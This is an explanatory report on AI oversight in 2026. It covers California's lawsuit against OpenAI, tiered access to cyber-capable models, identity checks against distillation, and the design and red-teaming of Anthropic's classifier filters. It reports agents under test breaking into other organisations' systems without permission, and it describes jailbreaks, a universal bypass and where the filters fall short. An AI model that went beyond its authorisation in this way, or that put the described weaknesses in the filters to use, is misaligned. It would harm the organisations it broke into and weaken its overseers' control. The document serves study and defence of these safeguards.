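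Others want common standards first, so that an assessment means the same thing at every company. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's framework, which has 47 co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits. Technical methods can also make testing fairer. In one arrangement that MINT Lab describes, Google can't see the assessor's test questions, so it can't train a model to answer them.

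Standards take time to agree, however, and developers release new models every few weeks. Before all the standards are settled, a legislature could start with a narrow power to delay a release until the developer has filed its safety report and given assessors a minimum period with the final version. An official could check both conditions without deciding how much risk is acceptable, which would leave little room for political discretion. But a developer could still meet both conditions and release a dangerous model.

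### California's case against OpenAI

A state that cannot block a release can still sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The case is an imperfect test of liability after release, because it concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents involved ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

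According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The attorney general cites 80 incidents in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, rather than 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

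California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations differently. The other remedies could matter much more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. A court order requiring these safeguards would impose controls on research, which most release laws leave to the developer.

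OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards.

Other cases test liability for a released product more directly. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. At least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users before California filed its case. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia, in Canada, has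 sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to secure their tests before an accident. They may also be more reluctant to volunteer information, since the state is using OpenAI's own incident reports against it. Legal duties to report incidents, such as those in SB 53, matter more if companies fear that candour will get them sued.

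## Deciding who may use which version

A developer can release different versions of a model to different users. Cybersecurity is the main reason to do so. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems before criminals do, may need the same code from a model as a criminal would. A filter based only on the request can't distinguish the two, so developers also check who is asking and set the safeguards accordingly.

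### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, and so in who may use them. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that anyone can use Fable, directly or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its classifiers block requests such as writing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and most tasks in biological research, and older models handle those requests instead. According to Anthropic, the classifiers step in about 55% less often than in version 5.1. They could have become more accurate or just more lenient.

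Mythos is for people whose work Fable's filters would block. Customers get access through separate vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Each programme relaxes only the filters for its own field, so a customer approved for security work is still subject to the biology filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also prohibits some activities for every member, including extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage.

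The cyber programme has three access tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
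| Evidence, besides identity | A description of the work | Proof of professional testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show its skill through certified testers, published research or a redacted test report.

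Members normally have to accept data retention, but some organisations are exempt, contrary to longform.social's account of the 30-day rule. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI separates defensive from offensive work in a similar way. Daybreak Blue is its tier for defenders who want Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI used Blue access when it tested how well Astra could exploit recent browser flaws, so ordinary subscribers shouldn't expect the same performance.

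Daybreak Red covers authorised offensive work, such as penetration testing and exploit development. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. CNA reports that all Red customers could use its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, from the same day. OpenAI rates the new model Critical in cybersecurity and rated the older one High. Staging access let OpenAI observe the stronger model among a few customers first. CNA describes those customers as vetted but doesn't give the criteria, so outsiders can't compare OpenAI's vetting with Anthropic's.

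### From a passport to a permission

Suppose a regional water company wants three employees to test its own network with Mythos. Under Anthropic's programme, the application would go roughly as follows.

1. **Identity proof.** An administrator applies from the company's account and shows a physical photo ID, such as a passport. She may also have to take a live selfie, which makes a stolen scan less useful to an impostor.
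2. **Organisation check.** She gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, for example in a public registry. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.
3. **Tier review.** Anthropic compares the planned work and the evidence with the tiers. If the company asks for Red Team Access and already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets Defense Access while the review continues.
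4. **Entitlement.** Anthropic records on the company's account which tier it may use. The approval doesn't carry over to the company's other accounts. On business plans, the administrator usually has to assign the tier to a role or to a workspace, a separate area with its own users and settings.
5. **Enforcement.** The service applies the tier's safeguards to requests from that role or workspace, and the ordinary ones to everyone else's. If a company using the API exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.
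6. **Continuing review.** Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags.
7. **Revocation.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Several of these steps rely on the customer's honesty. Applicants for Red Team Access give only a signed promise that they run background checks and control their employees' devices. On Team plans, Defense Access automatically applies to every user, so Anthropic verifies the organisation and trusts it to supervise its users.

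Stolen credentials are another weakness. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can pose as the customer. Defense Access on the API currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow these keys for Defense Access and will require a login method that a fake website can't capture. It recommends a system that gives a program temporary credentials after checking where the program is running.

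### Cloud platforms and products built on the model

Many customers buy a model through a cloud company that handles the account and the bill. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google. A tier offered only on Anthropic's own website would leave out nearly half of its sales.

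To connect the two accounts, an applicant runs a command that proves she administers the cloud account, and then turns on the approved tier there. The cloud platform must also support the monitoring that comes with the tier. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support, so for now the programme admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Governments have a separate route. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced on 30 November that approved US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Bedrock in Amazon's government cloud.

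A verified customer might also give unverified people access to the model. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each service a member offers to clients. A security firm can apply to use Mythos for a client if its own staff run the model and review the results before handing them over. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because these would give unverified users almost the same access as the verified firm.

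### Accounts that look risky

Tiers give verified customers more access than the public. Developers can also use a risk score to restrict some accounts, whose owners may never know. They could calculate the score from signals such as payment details, location, past violations and the pattern of requests.

OpenAI uses an assessment of this kind with Astra. For accounts it considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also considers more context when it monitors these accounts, which helps it detect attacks split across several conversations. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it assesses the risk, or whether users can see and challenge the result.

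Refusing more requests is milder than closing the account, and there is a statistical reason to prefer it. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. Its risk score flags 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- 800 attackers
- 9,990 harmless users

Only about 7% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, so banning every flagged account would shut out more than 12 harmless users for each attacker. If the service only narrows the permitted answers, most of the 9,990 harmless users will notice nothing, because they never ask for help with hacking. The restriction would mainly affect harmless security professionals who get a bad score.

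Keeping a score secret makes it harder to game, but it also leaves users guessing how it works. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026) reports an unconfirmed theory among users of the NodeSeek forum that Anthropic gives each new account a hidden rating and blocks the account if the rating falls too low. They believe that changing devices often, using a proxy (a computer that relays someone's traffic) or buying a subscription immediately after signing up lowers the rating. If such a score exists, it would need other evidence too, because a consultant who travels for work could easily do all three.

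### Rules on country and ownership

Developers also exclude customers because of where they are or who controls them. In 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled by companies from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule includes any firm in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50%. Anthropic worried that the owners could use its models to develop competing AI. Another reason, according to The Decoder, was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies.

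A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) explains that it clarifies the 2025 rule, although some Russian media presented it as a new ban. An employee of a Russian company can't use Claude for that company even while working abroad, but a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local firm can still use it. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* notes that the policy covers the API, cloud platforms and resellers as well as Anthropic's own apps.

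Checking ownership is harder than checking an address. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dublin firm, yet it can outvote the other owners at both levels. A rule based only on the multiplied share would give the firm access, so the policy also has to cover control. To apply the policy, a reviewer needs the ownership records of every company in the chain, and some countries don't publish them.

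Companies that build products on these models have to pass the rules on to their own users. Sourcegraph, which makes software for searching and writing code, tightened its regional blocks in August 2026, partly to meet its AI providers' requirements. It planned to interrupt service temporarily for users in unsupported regions before the final date, which gives customers whose location was misidentified a chance to complain.

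Anthropic's filings for its share sale suggest how much business had got past its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports the estimate from an amended filing of 2 November. Customers worldwide who broke Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms paid it an estimated $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, out of total revenue of $33.242 billion. Because the estimate covers all such customers, wherever they are, it shouldn't be read as revenue from Russia and China. It also isn't a forecast of lost sales.

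The percentage doesn't show when Anthropic identified these customers. Its checks were too weak if it learned of the violations only after months of payments, but if it knew earlier and kept serving the customers, the checks worked and the company didn't act on the results. Auditors of an access gate should therefore compare the date of each finding with the date the customer lost access.

Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced its rules more strictly in August and September. Experts told the newspaper that investors might have reacted badly if the company had broken them. A share sale can therefore encourage stricter enforcement, although the same violations had brought in money for most of the year.

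### Illicit distillation as a test of identity checks

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a standard way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model. A competitor can also use it to copy another company's model, but this takes a huge number of answers. If the developer has banned the competitor, collecting them also takes a huge number of false accounts. Illicit distillation is therefore a demanding test of identity checks.

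In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese AI companies had harvested Claude's answers. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, no more than many ordinary users send, so a limit on each account's usage would hardly have interfered with the harvesting.

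The companies gained access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude to people who can't buy it directly. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic over its API and third-party cloud platforms. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. During a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

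Closing accounts faster helps only if new ones are hard to get. If each account lasts 20 days, a network of 20,000 accounts has to open 1,000 new ones a day. If the developer finds and closes each account within two days, the network needs at least 10,000 a day. A script can open that many if signing up takes only an email address, but finding 10,000 people a day with passports and matching faces is much harder. Developers can't ask every user for a passport without losing many honest users, so they may ask only when an account looks suspicious.

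Anthropic built classifiers that recognise the request patterns of distillation, and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that spot suspicious API traffic. It also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and took measures to make its answers less useful for training a copy. This last defence can work even if an impostor passes the identity check, but a developer has to make sure it doesn't also make the answers worse for everyone else.

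Developers cannot easily measure how much such defences reduce harvesting. A developer can count the exchanges on fraudulent accounts it has found, but a fall in that number could mean that harvesters gave up or got better at hiding. To estimate the percentage reduction, the developer also has to assume how much they would have taken without the defences. A more direct test is to hire a team to open false accounts and harvest answers, then record how many the team collects before the developer stops it. The result would apply only to the methods the team tried.

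The proxy market also has many customers who aren't building a rival model. Vedomosti cites an estimate that Russians spend 100–150 million roubles a month on foreign AI models through Chinese proxies. Their ordinary questions help to hide distillers' queries, so strict regional rules may unintentionally make distillation harder to detect.

### People the checks wrongly exclude

Checks strict enough to stop a proxy network will also stop some legitimate users. Ivan Kopylov, an executive at the Russian company MWS AI, estimated that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had faced restrictions, ranging from a request for identification to a complete block. Vedomosti reports that he also estimated that fewer than 5% of the users Anthropic asked to verify their identity succeeded. He gave no published method for either figure. A low pass rate would be expected if most of these users were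 in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. But some may have been Russians living abroad whom the check wrongly rejected, and the rate doesn't show how many.

Appeals give a partial measure of wrongful bans. Suppose a developer bans 100,000 accounts, 2,000 owners appeal and 200 succeed. One appeal in ten succeeds, but only 0.2% of the bans are overturned. The true share of wrongful bans is probably higher than 0.2%, because many people will open another account or switch to a competitor without appealing. It could be much lower than 10%, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The developer could narrow the range by having a reviewer re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

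Individuals can apply for Defense Access under Anthropic's cyber programme, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug bounty hunters. George Liu, a blogger who describes his application in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, had also enrolled in OpenAI's comparable programme. But individuals need a paid plan and an accepted physical ID. Someone whose passport has expired, or who fled a country without one, can fail at the first step however skilled they are.

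Red Team Access is closed to individuals and hard for small firms to get. A testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference. Each requirement makes it harder for a criminal to pose as a testing firm, but together they favour established companies over new or one-person firms, however skilled.

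Anthropic also refuses some organisations because of their circumstances. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns, but an honest applicant can do little about the laws of its country. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps if they lacked a document but hardly at all if Anthropic objects to where they operate.

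### Whether restrictions help attackers more than defenders

The main objection to access tiers is that attackers can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards, while defenders such as a hospital's security team wait for approval. Hugging Face had a similar problem when closed models blocked its investigation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, so access has become a competitive advantage in the security business.

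OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that, without safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

The strength of the objection depends on how good the freely available models are. If they can already find and exploit the same flaws, withholding a model from the public mainly harms defenders. The restriction denies attackers a capability they can't get elsewhere only if those models are much weaker. Brad Medairy of the consultancy Booz Allen, whom Anthropic quotes, claims that US models are clearly ahead of other countries' models at discovering flaws. His company took part in Anthropic's limited-access programme, so he isn't neutral, and he compares countries rather than open and closed models.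 If he is right, the restrictions do keep something valuable from attackers, but each defender who is wrongly refused access also loses more.

Developers' best argument for temporarily restricting a model is that it gives defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Booz Allen says that one analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and helped develop exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

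These numbers count the flaws found, but a head start only helps if someone repairs them before it ends. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. Even if all of them were among the 588 unknown flaws, CNA's report does not account for the other 284. Three security organisations warn in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Wider access to Mythos would help if it led to more repairs, but could make the problem worse if it only added to the list of unrepaired flaws.

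Anthropic distributes the results of Claude Mythos 5 more widely than the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security service instead uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. Anthropic is also building Mythos into other companies' security products and has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

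This approach suits a hospital that wants its software repaired, and it removes most of the need to judge the hospital's staff. It could still help an attacker who scans stolen code, because a detailed description of a flaw makes an exploit easier to write. The provider therefore has to check that the customer owns the code.

Developers' confidence in their filters has also changed quickly. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in early June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model generally. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked security work with both defensive and offensive uses. Researchers soon found a way around the classifiers, and the resulting US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model. This supports the case for checking users' identities as well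 as their requests, and shows that a public version can briefly give attackers capabilities that verified defenders had to apply for.

Finished results, such as a list of suggested patches, are least useful to people whose job is to attack systems. A penetration tester has to show a client that a flaw can be exploited, which usually means writing the exploit. If her firm is too new to qualify for Red Team Access, she can use an open-weight model instead, and no developer can see what she does with it.

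## Filtering requests and answers while the model runs

A penetration tester without special access has to use the public version of a model, where a filter checks each of her requests. The filter must work within fractions of a second, use little computing power compared with the model it protects, and withstand people who try thousands of ways around it. Anthropic has described two generations of such a filter. The second, Constitutional Classifiers++, dates from January 2026 and needs about 96% less computing power than the first.

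### The 2025 system and its costs

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter made of two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Both learned from a "constitution", a written list of the content to allow and the content to block. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic built the classifiers in three steps:

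1. It had Claude generate a large number of example requests and answers for each category in the constitution.
2. It varied the examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trained the classifiers on the results, together with a set of harmless requests from a contractor, to limit false refusals.

If a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

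Anthropic tested the filter with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. It cut the share that got a harmful answer out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the compute needed for each answer by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 more refusals and wasn't statistically significant. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day would need a much larger sample, because a real increase of that size would mean about 3,800 more refusals every day.

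People can devise attacks that a fixed set of prompts doesn't include, so Anthropic also tested its classifiers against human attackers. In a two-month trial of an earlier prototype, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then held a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The demonstration favoured attackers because they got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

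### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 output classifier took the model's answer as input without the user's question. An answer such as "Stir it in slowly and keep the mixture cold" could come from a cooking lesson or from instructions for making an explosive, and only the rest of the conversation shows which.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the new design at less than half the rate they did in the old one. Refusals on live traffic also fell by nearly half, because context helps to clear innocent answers as well as to catch harmful ones. But the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

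### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the costly classifier

To reduce the computing power needed, the researchers arranged a small and a large classifier in a cascade, so that the large one checks only what the small one flags. If the small classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the service uses some extra computing power, but the user notices nothing. The developer can therefore make the small classifier much more sensitive than one that blocks requests by itself.

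The average cost of checking an exchange is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

where *c₁* is the cost of the first stage, *c₂* the cost of the second, and *e* the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. If the stages cost 1 and 10 units and the first passes on 10%, the average is 2 units instead of 10.

A cascade can't recover a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through. Its recall is

R = r₁ × r₂

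where *r₁* is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes on and *r₂* is the share of those that the second stage blocks. With 98% and 95%, the cascade catches 93.1%. Even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 98%.

The researchers' cascade needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing power and had almost the same rates of refusals and serious weaknesses. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but its first stage identifies the topic of a conversation, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

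### Reading the model's internal activations

The next change made the first stage almost free. To choose each token, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. It normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its score for token *t* is

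z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b

where *ψ_t* is the list of activations, *W* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into an estimated probability of harm. A score of −3 corresponds to about 5%, 0 to 50% and 2 to 88%.

A single word can produce a misleadingly high score, so during training the researchers averaged the scores of the last *M* tokens, with *M* set to 16:

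z̄_t = (1/M)·(z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})

In use, they replaced this with a running average, which in its usual form is

m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_{t−1}

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old tokens lose influence. The software then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and even a harmful answer usually begins with harmless words. If training penalised the probe for giving those words a low score, it would learn to suspect ordinary openings. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

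w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimated probability *p* moves away from the label: −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p). The researchers set *τ*, which controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, to 1.

If three points in an answer score −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe therefore learns almost entirely from the third point, which is where it detects the harm in a harmful exchange. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighting penalises it heavily, which is useful because a single false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

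For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, the probe caught nearly as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It worked best when it used activations from all the model's layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, so it was better suited to screening than to making the final decision. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

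### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any answer with a combined score above 0. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier's score is −1 instead, the combined score is 0.65 and the system stops the answer. A strong signal from one can therefore outweigh a weak signal from the other.

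The combination beat either classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers of different sizes. The combined classifiers could still make some of the same mistakes, since the researchers trained the probe in these experiments to reproduce a larger classifier's judgements.

In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter checks real requests without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. At 1,000,000 requests a day, that would mean about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

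This table compares the four designs. It lists the computing power each filter uses as a percentage of what the older design used.

| Design | Cost | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
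| Probe with combined scores | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4 and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. The researchers measured a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the fall from that rate is only about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs immediately before it, so its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

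### What 1,700 hours of attacks established

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to try to make the final system give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such weakness, after 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

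This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, even for experienced people with a financial incentive. It is much weaker evidence that the final system is more robust than the earlier ones, because the final system's rate is based on a single discovery. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the older design would still produce at most one about 12% of the time, and a system no better than the two-stage cascade would do so about 48% of the time.

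The test conditions also changed between designs. Testers of the last two systems received example questions and marking criteria, which should have helped them. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions with new ones that could have been easier or harder.

The test also didn't cover help with hacking, and it didn't count an attack as serious if it extracted answers to only one or two questions. But an attacker who gets past the filter may get worse answers. With some jailbreaks, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied a lot between jailbreaks, so a better one might avoid most of it.

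During development, the researchers found that faults in the surrounding software could let attackers bypass classifiers that were working correctly. A release team therefore has to test attacks against the complete service that users will reach, as well as against the classifier alone.

### Judging an answer before it is complete

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it. If a filter checks only complete answers, the service must either hold back the text until the check is done or let the user read the whole answer before it is checked.

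If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 600-token answer until it is complete leaves the user looking at an empty screen for 12 seconds. As a compromise, the developer can keep the display 50 tokens behind the model. The user then waits only one extra second, and the filter can stop a harmful passage before any of it appears if it detects the harm within the passage's first 50 tokens.

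The service can instead show each token as soon as the model generates it and cut the answer off if the filter flags it. This adds no delay, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. A third option is to remove the answer from the screen after showing it. This can spare someone who came across disturbing text by accident, but it does little against an attacker who is recording the screen, and nothing when the answer has gone to another company's program through an API.

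Whether to check text before showing it or while it streams depends on how much harm a fragment can do. A short delay is justified to keep weapons instructions off the screen, but for an insult, cutting off or retracting the answer may be enough. When an agent is about to delete a file or send a payment, the service has to finish the check first because it can't retract the action.

Streaming also gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. If the filter had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each of 600 tokens, and the chances were independent, it would wrongly stop 5.8% of harmless answers. The real figure would be lower because scores for neighbouring tokens are closely related. The probe averages its scores to reduce these false alarms.

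Test results can miss the harm done when a filter stops an answer late. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If a filter stops an answer in its last sentence, the attacker already has nearly all of it. Testers can measure this by recording how much of each harmful answer the user would have seen.

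### Setting the threshold and the safety margin

The simplest way to set a threshold is to decide how many harmless requests the filter may block. The researchers compared their probes and classifiers by setting each one to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A developer with 100,000 harmless conversations could do the same by scoring them all and placing the threshold just below the 100th highest score. It would then run known attacks through the filter to measure recall.

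This method doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right share. For that, the developer has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *F* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p·H > (1 − p)·F, or p > F/(F + H)

If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That means blocking even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Nobody can precisely measure the harm of a rare catastrophe, and a classifier's score may not be an accurate probability. But the calculation shows why a careful developer might knowingly block many harmless requests.

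Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as well, and this band of requests is called the safety margin. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

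The margin also protects against imperfect filtering. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests that are probably harmless, and would need a stronger jailbreak to get dangerous help. But the margin also causes more false refusals, which increased when Anthropic retrained the classifier after the June bypass. The filter could also be crude at launch. The day after Fable 5 came out, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and the service switched him to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the same question soon got a normal answer.

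For GPT-6.2, OpenAI adjusted when the model itself declines a request. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI changed how both models respond to high-risk requests after tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Making a model decline more readily can compensate for weaker jailbreak resistance, but honest users are likely to notice the change too.

### Why Fable's filters now step in less often

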